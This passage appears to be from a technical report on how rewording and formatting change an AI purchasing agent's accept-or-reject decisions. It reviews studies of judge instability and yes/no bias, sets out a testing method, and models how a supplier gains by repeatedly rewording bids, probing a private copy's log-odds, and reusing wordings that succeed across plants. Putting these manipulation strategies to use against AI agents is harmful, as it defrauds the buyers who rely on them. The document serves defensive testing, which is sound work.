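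The estimate has an important weakness because the researchers ran each version of each question only once. It therefore includes any variation that would occur between runs of the same text, so they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of wording. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which reduces this variation but may not remove it, and GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning.

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step clearly raised its accuracy but only slightly reduced the loss from rewording. With typing errors, deleted words and extra spaces, it lost 2.79 points without this reasoning and 2.38 points with it. A judging model also rated the written reasoning as worse when the text had these changes.

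### Verdicts from models used as judges

A model used as a judge rates a text or picks the better of two. This is closer than an exam to what a purchasing agent does when comparing bids. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted changed verdicts directly, and ran each prompt twice to find out how many would have changed without any rewording.

Researchers gave 25 judging models 880 items from four tasks. The models had to say whether a statement was accurate, rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, pick the more relevant of two passages, or pick the response that people had preferred. For each item, they used two instructions with the same meaning, such as asking whether a statement was "factually correct" and asking whether it was "accurate".

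For five of the judges, the table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The first number in each cell is for a reworded instruction, and the second is for an identical one.

| Judge | Accurate or not | More relevant passage | Coherence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 / 1.0 | 3.6 / 0.2 | 26.4 / 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.4 / 0.8 | 1.8 / 0.8 | 16.0 / 9.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.2 / 0.8 | 2.8 / 0.6 | 16.8 / 9.6 |
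| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.2 / 9.2 | 5.6 / 3.8 | 38.4 / 33.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6 / 0.2 | 10.4 / 0.8 | 33.2 / 0.0 |

Llama 3 8B nearly always gave the same verdict when the prompt was identical, but it changed about one in nine of its verdicts on factual accuracy when given a different instruction. It therefore had little sampling randomness but considerable effective randomness. Testing it only by repeating the same prompt would have made it look almost perfectly reliable.

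DeepSeek V4 Flash changed a third of its coherence ratings when the prompt stayed the same, so rewording could add little further instability. Subtracting this rate from the rate of change under rewording would make the judge look robust to wording, even though its ratings were unstable under both conditions. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left results out of their averages if a judge gave the same answer on fewer than 90 percent of repeated prompts.

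Among the remaining results, rewording added 18.1 percentage points of disagreement on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on preferred responses and 3.4 on relevance. Several judges came from the same company and may share weaknesses, so the researchers did not treat them as independent evidence. After accounting for this, only the increases for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect the researchers had chosen to count as practically important.

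The five-point scale does not fully explain the result for coherence, although it offers more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no question. When the researchers reduced the scale to two values, the effect on coherence was still the largest of the four. Coherence was also the task on which the fewest judges were accurate. If purchasing agents behave similarly, an agent that scores bids for general quality will be less stable than one that checks whether a bid meets a stated requirement.

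The study has two limitations for a buyer. It reworded only the instruction, not the text being judged, so it does not directly measure what a supplier could do. The researchers also had no independent party confirm that the paired instructions meant the same thing. They had already withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark in which one instruction accidentally reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that answered correctly under both instructions would have looked inconsistent. That version also always placed the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time appeared perfectly stable.

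### Opinions and moral questions

Tests on opinion questions are relevant because many business decisions have no answer key. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. The models ran under deterministic settings and had to answer "yes", "no" or "neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. The researchers attribute the differences to training and reasoning design more than to size. This comparison can't establish the cause because the five models differ in many ways, but Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that size did not predict stability among judges from the same family.

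Effects are much larger when the form of the question determines which word the model must use. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas and collected about 1.35 million answers. Some versions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. A model with a settled view should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Huang also varied whether the prompt listed "yes" or "no" first.

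When "yes" was listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed an action 91 percentage points less often if endorsing it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". Huang attributes 70 of those points to the model's preference for the word "no" and 21 to its preference for the option listed last. These figures are for the model with extended reasoning switched off and exclude some replies that Huang could not score.

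GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the same yes-or-no test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and balanced their order, the model tended to agree with whatever the question proposed. With reasoning off, it endorsed an action 42 points more often when asked whether it approved than when asked whether it opposed. The effect was smaller in some settings with more reasoning but did not disappear. If this carries over to purchasing, a supplier would do better with a form that asks the agent to approve its terms than with one that asks for objections.

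Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 showed several of these effects with reasoning off and only small ones at its maximum reasoning setting, while Claude Sonnet 5 clearly tended to agree with the question. All these tests used a temperature of 1, but sampling randomness alone would not push thousands of answers in the same direction.

### Small order effects on clearer cases

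Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found much smaller effects from the order of options in eleven models, some of which were also in the study of dilemmas. They mainly studied sycophancy, the tendency to give way when a user disagrees. Those results concern persuasion, because a user's pushback adds content, but the researchers also checked whether the order of options had affected their measurements.

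In one study, models judged whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong or acceptable. Each model answered each question 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. Listing an option first raised its share of the answers by only 2.1 percentage points. For 82.7 percent of model-question pairs, all 33 answers were the same. Changing which letter stood for which answer had no effect.

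GPT-5 mini was the main exception. When asked to answer again after a user's comment, it favoured the first option by 15.8 points if it could reply freely, but the last option by 23.3 points if it had to say "yes" or "no". A supplier who learned this model's position bias from one kind of form could therefore choose the wrong position on another.

GPT-6 Astra is the newest model in any of these tests. Neither reversing the options in the original question nor using a different order in the follow-up made a difference to its later answers, but the check covered only 60 questions. Astra also ran with its reasoning on, because users cannot switch it off, while nine of the other ten models ran with little or none. It is therefore unclear whether Astra's stability came from its reasoning or from other improvements.

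Two wordings of a user's confident opinion differed in effect by at most 1 point for eight of the ten models compared, but two wordings of a mild objection differed by about 20 points for Claude Sonnet 5. A test that used only one kind of comment could easily have missed this variation.

The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. The dilemmas are designed to be hard. In the sycophancy study, each model gave the same answer in all 21 initial trials for most of the 240 stories, which left few decisions close enough for a change of order to reverse. Pushback also had more effect on close decisions, with a confident opinion moving answers about 40 points more on questions where the model's own answers had been divided. Offers from suppliers may well include more close cases than these stories did, because suppliers have a strong incentive to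 set prices near the most a buyer will accept.

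## How to measure the effect of wording on one kind of decision

Published results differ so much between models and tasks that a buyer cannot use them to estimate its own agent's flip rate, and has to test the agent on its own kind of offer. The basic test is to write many versions of each offer, give them all to the agent, and count how often the decision changes. The hard part is making sure that the versions mean the same thing and that only the wording caused the changes.

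### Choosing the decision and the offers

The test should cover one decision, and the agent should make it exactly as it would in practice. For the valve manufacturer, the decision is whether to accept a supplier's bid for a component. The tester changes only the supplier's text and keeps the model version, the buyer's instructions, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the form of the answer fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) sets a similar rule for rewording prompts: every version must keep the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Otherwise the software might misread the answers to one version, and the tester would mistake the misreadings for an effect of wording.

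The stakes determine how small an effect the test must be able to detect. If a wrong acceptance costs $60,000, as in the valve example, a 2 percent chance of making that mistake costs the manufacturer $1,200 per bid on average. For a $50 refund, the same chance costs $1. Before running the test, the tester should write down the cost of a wrong acceptance and of a wrong refusal.

The offers should be real, and it helps to collect two groups. A random sample of past offers shows how often wording matters in ordinary business. A set of borderline offers shows what a supplier could gain by aiming for the agent's threshold. If there are too few borderline offers, the tester can take a real offer and raise its price in steps until the agent starts to refuse. The tester should report the two groups separately because clear cases can hide what happens in close ones. When Messing had three models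 judge whether chatbot replies were safe, about 94 percent were safe, and the variation was concentrated in the borderline 6 percent.

The test also needs some offers that any sensible buyer would accept and some that none would accept, because an agent that ignores the offers and refuses them all has a flip rate of zero. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, similarly require a model to respond the same way to prompts with the same purpose and differently to prompts with different purposes.

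### Writing and checking the variants

The variants should cover what a supplier might plausibly do to the text. A script can make the mechanical changes, such as reordering clauses, turning a paragraph into a table or altering the spacing. Rewording needs a writer, and preferably several, including language models from different developers and people who have written bids. Kunievsky and Evans instead translated each prompt through a series of very different languages and back into English. The tester should label every variant with its author and the kind of change, to find out which changes matter.

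Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, kept a paraphrase only if it shared less than 80 percent of its words with the original. That rule suits a study of rewording, but a buyer should not use it because it excludes changes to formatting alone. A supplier can change only the line breaks, and Liu and Chu found that stray spaces usually change a model's internal state more than synonyms do.

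Their checks on meaning are more useful to a buyer. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and then judged whether each one asked for exactly the same information as the original. Another model tested whether the two texts implied each other, which helps catch added or missing conditions. People then judged about 1,250 of the pairs, with 92 to 98 percent agreement depending on the dataset. If even 5 percent of the variants change the meaning, nearly 10 percent of random pairs contain at least one of them, and the measured flip rate could be too high by nearly 10 percentage points.

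People should therefore make the final check when money is at stake. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives its human checkers a list that also works for contracts. They had to mark the meaning as changed if a paraphrase:

- flipped a negation
- changed a number
- changed or omitted a name or date
- changed the modality (for example, "shall deliver" became "may deliver")
- reversed a comparison
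- swapped the subject and the object
- added, weakened or omitted anything else that altered the claim

The checkers were told to ignore differences in wording, word order or style. They repaired faulty paraphrases instead of discarding them, to avoid losing the most unusual wordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) had at least three people judge each pair and took the majority view. A buyer could be stricter and repair any variant that even one checker objects to.

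A script can catch some altered figures. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accepts a paraphrase only if it contains the same numbers as the original. But this check would miss a paraphrase that changed "30 days for delivery and 60 days for payment" to "60 days for delivery and 30 days for payment", because both numbers would still be there.

Implications are harder to check than terms. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a question about which two terms describe weather. One option was "wind direction and amount of erosion", and the paraphrase was "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected that the paraphrase no longer fitted the question exactly, because the answer was supposed to be terms. The same could happen if the buyer's instructions require a delivery date and a variant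 gives a number of days after signing. Checkers should read each variant alongside the buyer's instructions and ask whether a careful buyer could draw a different conclusion from it.

### Running the variants

The tester should give the agent each variant several times, with the same settings it will have in use. The repeats measure sampling randomness, which should be zero in a deterministic setup. The tester should also randomize the order of the runs, because a provider may update its model during the test and the change could look like an effect of wording. Messing recommends a small pilot to identify the largest sources of variation, and found that repeats usually contributed much less than other sources. After two or three runs per variant, extra calls are probably better used on new variants and offers.

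If the agent samples its answers, each run needs its own seed. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer 500 multiple-choice questions 100 times. When every answer had its own seed, Ali detected no link between which questions the model got right in the same pass. When all the questions in a pass shared a seed, the same random numbers pushed many answers towards the same letter, and the share of each letter varied between passes about 12 times as much as chance would explain.

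Ali's correct answers were spread almost evenly over the letters, so these pushes cancelled out in the total score. They would not cancel in a purchasing test where "A" always means "accept", so one seed could make the agent look generous on every offer. Solved examples at the start of the prompt can cause a similar problem. When the questions in a pass shared the same examples, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from those examples.

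For each run, the tester records the full reply, the decision and, if the provider reveals them, the log-odds of "accept" against "reject". The tester can estimate an offer's decision margin and wording noise from the log-odds across its variants. This helps most with offers that the agent never accepts during the test. If the agent accepts none of 30 variants, the true share it would accept could still be as high as about 10 percent. Log-odds that average −3 with a standard deviation of 1 would suggest a share nearer 0.1 percent, provided the margin model holds that far from the average.

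### Splitting the variance into offer, wording and run

The tester can now work out how much of the variation in decisions comes from each source. Let Y be 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. For one variant of one offer, let p be the chance of acceptance over repeated runs. Let q be the average of p over all variants of that offer, and μ the average of q over all offers. Any single decision then differs from the overall average by

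Y − μ = (q − μ) + (p − q) + (Y − p)

The three brackets depend on the offer, the wording and the run respectively. The second averages to zero over the variants of any offer, and the third averages to zero over the runs of any variant. Squaring both sides and taking the average therefore removes the cross terms, leaving

Var(Y) = Var(q) + E[(p − q)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

where Var is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and E is an average over everything tested. The terms on the right are the offer variance, the wording variance and the run variance. Kunievsky and Evans use the same split for prompts that vary in purpose and phrasing.

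Suppose a deterministic agent accepts one offer in 0 percent of its variants, a second in 10 percent and a third in 50 percent. Repeated runs of the same variant always give the same decision, so p is 0 or 1 for each variant and the run variance is zero.

| Offer | Share of variants accepted, q | Wording variance, q(1 − q) | Squared distance from the mean, (q − μ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 | 0.04 |
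| B | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| C | 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| *Average* | *20%* | *0.113* | *0.047* |

The agent accepts 20 percent of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Wording accounts for 0.113 of this, or 71 percent, and differences between offers account for the rest. The flip rate for one offer, 2q(1 − q), is twice its wording variance, so the average flip rate is 2 × 0.113, or 23 percent. These figures treat the shares as exact. If the shares came from only ten variants per offer, the tester should multiply the wording variance by 10/9, because a small sample understates the spread. The flip rate would then be 25 percent.

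An agent that is unaffected by wording could produce the same acceptance rates by sampling. For example, it might accept each variant of offer C with probability one half. A tester who ran each variant once could not tell whether wording or sampling caused the differences, which is why Romanou and colleagues could give only an upper bound for the effect of wording.

Repeats solve the problem. Let D(same) be how often two runs of the same variant disagree, and D(different) how often single runs of two different variants of an offer disagree. D(same) is twice the run variance, and D(different) is twice the sum of the wording and run variances. Therefore,

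wording variance = ( D(different) − D(same) ) / 2

If the agent in the example had a D(different) of 22.7 percent and a D(same) of 5 percent, the wording variance would be 0.088 and the run variance 0.025, so wording would account for 55 percent of the total instead of 71 percent. If both rates were 22.7 percent, wording would have no effect. The tester should report both rates and their difference, because a supplier can also resubmit the same text.

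### What studies that separate the sources have found

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 10 prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 replies from each model to each prompt. The choice of prompt explained 36 percent of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but only 4 percent of the variance in their number. Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt explained 11 percent and 34 percent, respectively. Since the same set of prompts can matter a lot for one outcome and very little for another, a buyer should measure the decision it cares about.

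The 36 percent includes the effect of changes in content, so it doesn't estimate the effect of surface form alone. Five of the prompts added content, such as an example or a creative persona. Four others made minor changes to the wording, format, order or spelling, and their originality scores were about the same as the original prompt's. One of these four was not a true variant, because it banned titles and colons, which led the models to give fewer ideas. Counting new instructions as variants can make the wording share look large when surface form hardly matters.

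Messing found much smaller shares for wording. In a test with 200 exam questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats, wording explained 2.7 percent of the variance, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. In the safety test, the choice of judging model explained 44 percent of the variance, and the average effect of wording explained less than 0.5 percent. Another 12 percent came from wordings affecting some judges differently from others.

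These percentages describe the variance of an average score, so they give a buyer no reassurance about a single decision. Part of the effect of wording is specific to each question, so the same wording can make the model right on one question and wrong on another. For an average score, Messing's formula divides the variance of this part by the number of questions times the number of wordings, which is 800 for 200 questions and four wordings. A supplier submits one offer in one wording, so this part does not average out and may decide the contract, even though it almost vanishes from a benchmark score.

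Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, looked at individual questions instead. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values. Each model answered each question ten times in one wording with different seeds, and once in each of 30 wordings. They added the standard deviation over seeds to the standard deviation over wordings, and divided the total by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question. In those pairs, the combined noise from seeds and wordings was larger than the differences between models that the questions were meant to measure.

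The averages again hid some very unstable cases. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its first answer in 25 of the 29 other wordings, and its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale. The question still looked fairly reliable across the whole group of models, partly because four of them always gave the highest score. A buyer should therefore look at the result for each offer before averaging.

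This design has problems that a buyer should avoid. Some wordings included instructions to be friendly or combative, so not all of them were variants. The open models ran at temperature 1 when the seed varied but at 0 when the wording varied, so the two standard deviations describe different setups. GPT-4o ran at its default temperature and answered each wording only once, so its standard deviation across wordings may include sampling randomness. Claude's interface accepts no seed, and the researchers acknowledge that the zero they recorded for its sampling randomness is only a lower bound.

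### Errors that distort the result

The parser, the software that extracts the decision from the reply, can create a large false effect. One wording in Messing's exam test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded this wording. Including it and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share explained by wording from 2.7 to 70 percent.

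*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) measured the decision separately from its format. Eight small open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories, using four wordings of the instructions and three runs of each. They had to reply in JSON, a format that software can read. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON in 98.6 percent of replies to the original instructions, but in only about 31 percent of replies to two of the paraphrases. The researchers also searched the text of the replies for the category, which matched the original answer about 95 percent of the time. A strict parser would have lost about two thirds of the answers to those two paraphrases, although the rewording changed few of the decisions.

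Unreadable replies still matter because the buyer's software has to handle them. If it asks the agent again, the supplier gets another draw. The tester should count these replies separately and then handle them as the real system would. A sudden rise in unreadable replies for one variant is the usual sign of this problem, but a low overall rate does not rule it out. When Ali tested 24 models, only 1.3 percent of the 48,000 replies were unreadable, yet they affected 217 of the 500 questions. Refusals need the same care. Llama3.1-8B declined two of Nguyen and Ahmad's questions in every wording, and recording this as zero variation would have made the model look perfectly stable on those questions.

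A variant that changes the meaning often shifts many offers in the same direction or changes the decisions of several unrelated models. Either pattern could also be a real effect of surface form, so the checkers should reread the variant before the tester removes it. Rewording a question for convenience is also risky. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused the survey's own wording, "How important is God". The new wording produced the noisiest results of any question, with a median noise ratio of 1.45. Going back to the survey's wording reduced the ratio to 0.95.

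Testing too few variants can make an unsafe agent look safe. If 10 percent of an offer's variants would succeed, a test with five variants has a 59 percent chance of finding none of them. With 30 variants, the chance is 4 percent. A tester can check for this by dropping half the variants at random and seeing whether the results change much.

Adding more offers does not make up for using only one wording. In Messing's simulation with comparisons of chatbot replies, error ranges based on one wording and one judge should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons they did so only 78 percent of the time. The extra data narrowed the ranges without removing the error from the choice of wording and judge.

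Some measures also rise automatically with the number of variants, such as the share of paraphrase sets that contain at least one disagreement. Faghih and colleagues report that this share was as high as 47 percent, although average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less. If an offer succeeds in 10 percent of its variants, the chance of at least one disagreement is 41 percent with five variants and 88 percent with 20. The flip rate is 18 percent in both cases, so it is better for comparing tests of different sizes.

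Easy cases have the opposite effect. If the worked example included seven more offers, all of which the agent always accepts, the flip rate would fall from 23 to 7 percent and the share of variance due to wording would fall from 71 to 19 percent, even though the agent would be just as sensitive to wording on the original three. This problem is likely if the agent makes the same decision on all variants of nearly every offer, with log-odds far from zero. Reporting the flip rate at each price level would show where the close cases are.

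Finally, variants from a single author may be too alike. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a language model wrote five paraphrases of each benchmark question in response to one instruction. This is practical for more than 50,000 questions, but the paraphrases probably share the model's habits of phrasing. To check, the tester can compare the flip rate between variants by the same author with the rate between variants by different authors. If the second rate is clearly higher, the test needs more authors.

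## What repeated rewording is worth to the offeror

A test with random variants gives the buyer an acceptance rate, the share of variants that the agent accepts. The buyer's exposure is the money it can expect to lose to an offeror that keeps trying. Exposure depends on the acceptance rate, how many variants the offeror tries, what each try costs, and whether the offeror learns from the answers. The simplest case is blind resampling, in which the offeror picks variants at random and ignores earlier answers.

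### From one try to many

Suppose the agent accepts a share q of an offer's variants, and the supplier picks each variant independently. The agent refuses all N of them with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 5 percent, the chance of at least one acceptance is 23 percent after five tries, 64 percent after 20 and 99 percent after 100. A buyer that expected to accept one bad offer in 20 would accept nearly two in three from a supplier that writes 20 versions of each.

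That calculation requires the acceptance rate for a single offer, but testers often report an average over many. Suppose a tester finds an average rate of 5 percent over 100 overpriced offers. If the agent accepts 5 percent of the wordings of every offer, it will accept about 64 of the offers within 20 tries each. If it accepts five of the offers in every wording and the other 95 in none, it will accept only those five, however many times the offers are reworded.

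Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average rate into the formula gives an upper bound on the chance of at least one acceptance. They studied models that answer the same question many times, but the mathematics is the same for variants. At a rate of 5 percent, an offer has a 36 percent chance of being refused 20 times in a row. That chance is 100 percent at a rate of zero and 12 percent at a rate of 10 percent, so spreading the rates around the same average leaves more offers refused every time, an instance of Jensen's inequality. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes the same point about repeated security assessments, and notes that it applies even when the attempts on each case are independent.

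A Beta distribution is convenient for describing how acceptance rates differ between offers. It covers values from 0 to 1, and its two parameters, α and β, set its shape and give it an average of α/(α + β). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the average is 5 percent, but about 79 percent of offers have a rate below 1 percent and about 4 percent have a rate above one half. The chance of an acceptance within 20 tries is 17 percent, compared with 64 percent if every offer had a rate of 5 percent.

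The table compares four agents with the same average rate. The correlation is between decisions on two variants of the same offer, taken across all offers. For a Beta distribution it is 1/(α + β + 1).

| Tries | Same rate for every offer (correlation 0) | Beta(0.45, 8.55) (correlation 0.1) | Beta(0.05, 0.95) (correlation 0.5) | Always or never accepted (correlation 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
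| 5 | 23% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 17% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 69% | 23% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic in at least one setting. Bay and Yearick estimated values between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on two sets of mathematics problems, using logs with 10,000 answers to each problem. Those answers varied because of sampling rather than wording, and purchase offers may differ from each other less than mathematics problems do. A buyer therefore has to estimate the spread from its own tests.

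The chance falls further if the versions of an offer resemble each other. Suppose a supplier's 20 versions fall into four groups of five, and the agent gives the same answer to every version in a group. The supplier then effectively has only four tries. Its chance drops from 64 to 19 percent if all offers have the same rate, and from 17 to 10 percent under the Beta(0.05, 0.95) model.

Survey statisticians calculate the "effective" number of correlated observations as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. Bay and Yearick point out that this formula describes how precisely the observations estimate an average, not the chance that at least one succeeds, so it would be a mistake to use it here. For 20 tries and a correlation of 0.5, it gives fewer than two effective tries and a 9 percent chance of acceptance, about half the correct figure.

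### Estimating the spread from a test

The tester can estimate α and β from the number of accepted variants of each offer. Suppose 100 offers with ten variants each produce 50 acceptances. About 40 offers would have at least one acceptance if every offer had a rate of 5 percent, but only about 14 would if the rates followed Beta(0.05, 0.95). The tester can therefore count these offers to check quickly which agent in the table is the closest match.

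Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe a more exact method. For an offer with k acceptances among n variants, the Beta model gives this result a probability of

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variants from n, and B is the beta function, which standard statistical software can compute. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all the offers and finds the α and β that make the product largest. The fitted values then predict the chance of an acceptance after any number of tries.

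Kazdan and colleagues criticise the alternative of plotting success against the number of tries on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. The points on such a plot come from the same data, so their errors are correlated, and the curve may not yet be straight at the small numbers of tries that are practical in a test. The Beta method also allows a different number of variants for each offer, so the tester can use most of the variants on offers that the agent has rarely accepted. Those offers matter most for predicting the result of many tries.

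The prediction is still an extrapolation. Ten refusals are too few to tell whether an offer's true acceptance rate is zero or one in a thousand, but an offeror with thousands of tries would eventually succeed at the second rate. The method also assumes that each offer's acceptance rate stays fixed across tries, so it doesn't cover offerors that learn from the answers.

### When the offeror should stop

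Under the Beta model, each refusal is evidence that the offer is one the agent rarely accepts. After n refusals, the remaining offers follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + n, so the next try succeeds with probability α/(α + β + n). With the values used above, this is

0.05 / (1 + n)

The first try has a 5 percent chance of success. The second has a 2.5 percent chance if the first fails, and the tenth has a 0.5 percent chance if the first nine fail. The chance that all 20 tries are refused is 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.983 and so on, or 83 percent, which leaves the 17 percent chance of success shown in the table.

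An offeror should try again only while the expected gain from another try exceeds its cost. If an acceptance is worth $100, the expected gain from the next try after n failures is $5/(1 + n). At 10 cents a try, 49 tries are worthwhile and the fiftieth only breaks even. At $2 a try, the offeror should stop after two. Raising the cost from 10 cents to $2 reduces the offeror's chance of success from 20 to 7 percent and its average profit from about $16 to about $3.50.

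The lower cost is realistic if the offeror can test variants privately. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a typical search tried 20 rewordings of a research paper's abstract on an AI reviewer, took about five minutes and cost about $1. That is about five cents per rewording, even though the reviewer read the whole ten-page paper several times for each one. Resubmitting to a live purchasing agent may cost much more if it takes staff time or delays the sale.

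A larger gain justifies many more tries, but the chance of success does not rise in proportion. If the valve supplier could gain $60,000 at 10 cents a try, it could profitably make almost 30,000 tries, but its chance of success would be only 42 percent. Bay and Yearick show that, under a Beta model, the share of cases with no success after N tries eventually falls in proportion to N^(−α). With α = 0.05, halving that share takes about a million times as many tries.

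These results would change if every offer had the same 5 percent rate. A refusal would then carry no information, so each new try would still be worth $5. An offeror that paid $2 a try should keep trying until it succeeded.

An offeror with many offers does better to spread its tries across them than to repeat them on one. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among problems of unknown difficulty. They proved that, with a large pool of problems, the best policy is to try each one once before returning to any failures, because a problem is more likely to be hard if an attempt at it has failed than if nobody has tried it.

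Under the Beta model, 1,000 tries produce about 50 acceptances if each is spent on a new offer, but only about nine if the offeror makes up to 20 tries on each offer before moving on. Someone who submits hundreds of refund claims can therefore do well with one wording of each. A supplier with a single contract to win has no other offers to move on to, so it gains more from repeated rewording.

### The loss in dollars

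An acceptance rate does not show how bad the accepted offers are, but the margin model can if we express the wording noise in dollars instead of log-odds. Suppose each extra dollar per valve lowers the log-odds of acceptance by 0.5, and the wording noise is also 0.5 in log-odds. A typical change of wording then has the same effect as a $1 change in the price per valve, or $10,000 on a contract for 10,000 valves.

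Let s be this standard deviation in dollars, and let v be the amount the buyer loses, and the supplier gains, if the agent accepts. The agent would refuse the offer in an average wording, so it accepts only when the wording noise is greater than v. If the noise is normal, a supplier with N independent tries expects to gain

v × ( 1 − Φ(v/s)^N )

A higher overcharge earns more if it gets through but is less likely to do so. The table shows the overcharge that gives the supplier the largest expected gain.

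| Tries | Best overcharge | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain | With s = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75s | 23% | 0.17s | $1,700 |
| 20 | 1.4s | 81% | 1.1s | $11,000 |
| 100 | 2.0s | 90% | 1.8s | $18,000 |

These figures are for a supplier that knows the agent's threshold and the size of the noise, offers the same price on every try, and pays nothing for the tries. They also depend on the wording noise being the same size at every price and on the variants being independent. A supplier that lacks this knowledge or uses very similar variants will earn less.

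A supplier that can read the agent's log-odds from a private copy can earn more by finding the most favourable wording and then raising the price to just below the point of refusal. If it knew the noise exactly, it would gain on average about 0.4s with one wording, 1.9s with 20 and 2.5s with 100. Noise with heavier tails than the normal distribution would raise the figure for 100 wordings in particular.

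One argument holds that order effects and other flips matter little if wording decides only the cases in which the agent is nearly indifferent, because little is then at stake either way. The argument is partly right in this model. An overcharge of 3s has about a 0.1 percent chance of acceptance in any one wording, and 100 tries raise that only to 13 percent. Wording noise alone is unlikely to get an offer accepted at many times s above the agent's threshold.

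But the claim does not imply that s is small in dollars. When GPT-4o chose between a car and cash, its range of indifference could have been as wide as $9,000.

The argument also leaves out the offeror's ability to choose the wording. With one random wording, an overcharge costs the buyer at most 0.17s on average. If a supplier can try 20 wordings, its most profitable overcharge costs the buyer nearly seven times as much, even though the agent is no more sensitive to wording. If s is $100, a buyer that signs 1,000 contracts a year could lose over $110,000 a year to suppliers that each try 20 wordings.

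Finally, an agent can be indifferent between accepting and refusing at the wrong price. The purchasing agent was already close to accepting the overpriced valves in the letter, so a change of layout was enough to cost the manufacturer $60,000. The buyer's loss includes the error in the agent's threshold as well as the amount that wording adds, so a test that measures only s would miss most of it.

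### Reusing a wording that works

An offeror gets more lasting value from a successful wording than from a lucky random seed. If an agent samples its answers, it may accept an offer because of the random numbers drawn in that one run. The offeror usually cannot choose those numbers again, and another copy of the agent will draw its own. If the agent is deterministic, a wording that works once will work on every copy that receives the same input.

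Suppose a manufacturer runs the same agent at 50 plants, and each plant receives the valve offer separately. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the letter would succeed at about 23 plants and the table at about 26. With greedy decoding, the letter would fail at all 50 and the table would succeed at all 50. Greedy decoding makes results easier to reproduce, but it also means that an offer that succeeds at one plant will succeed at all of them.

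A supplier has reason to search longer if it can reuse a wording that works. Under the Beta model, a supplier that gained $100 from one acceptance and paid $2 a try would stop after two tries. If the same wording will work at 50 plants, success is worth $5,000 and the supplier should make up to 124 tries. Its chance of finding a wording that works rises from 7 to 24 percent, and each success costs the manufacturer 50 times as much.

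A supplier can count on a successful wording to work again only if the whole input is identical, including the buyer's instructions and any competing bids. If a plant adds its own delivery rules, its agent receives a different text and may give a different answer. The supplier can then benefit only from systematic effects of wording and format that carry over to the new input.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that such effects make AI reviewers easier to exploit than a group of people. A rewriting strategy can work on several AI models at once, whereas an author who learns to please one human reviewer gains little with the others. They tested this by having a model rewrite 60 conference papers once, at about 25 cents per paper. Across 24 combinations of rewriting instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, the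 average score rose by 0.45 points on a 1–10 scale.

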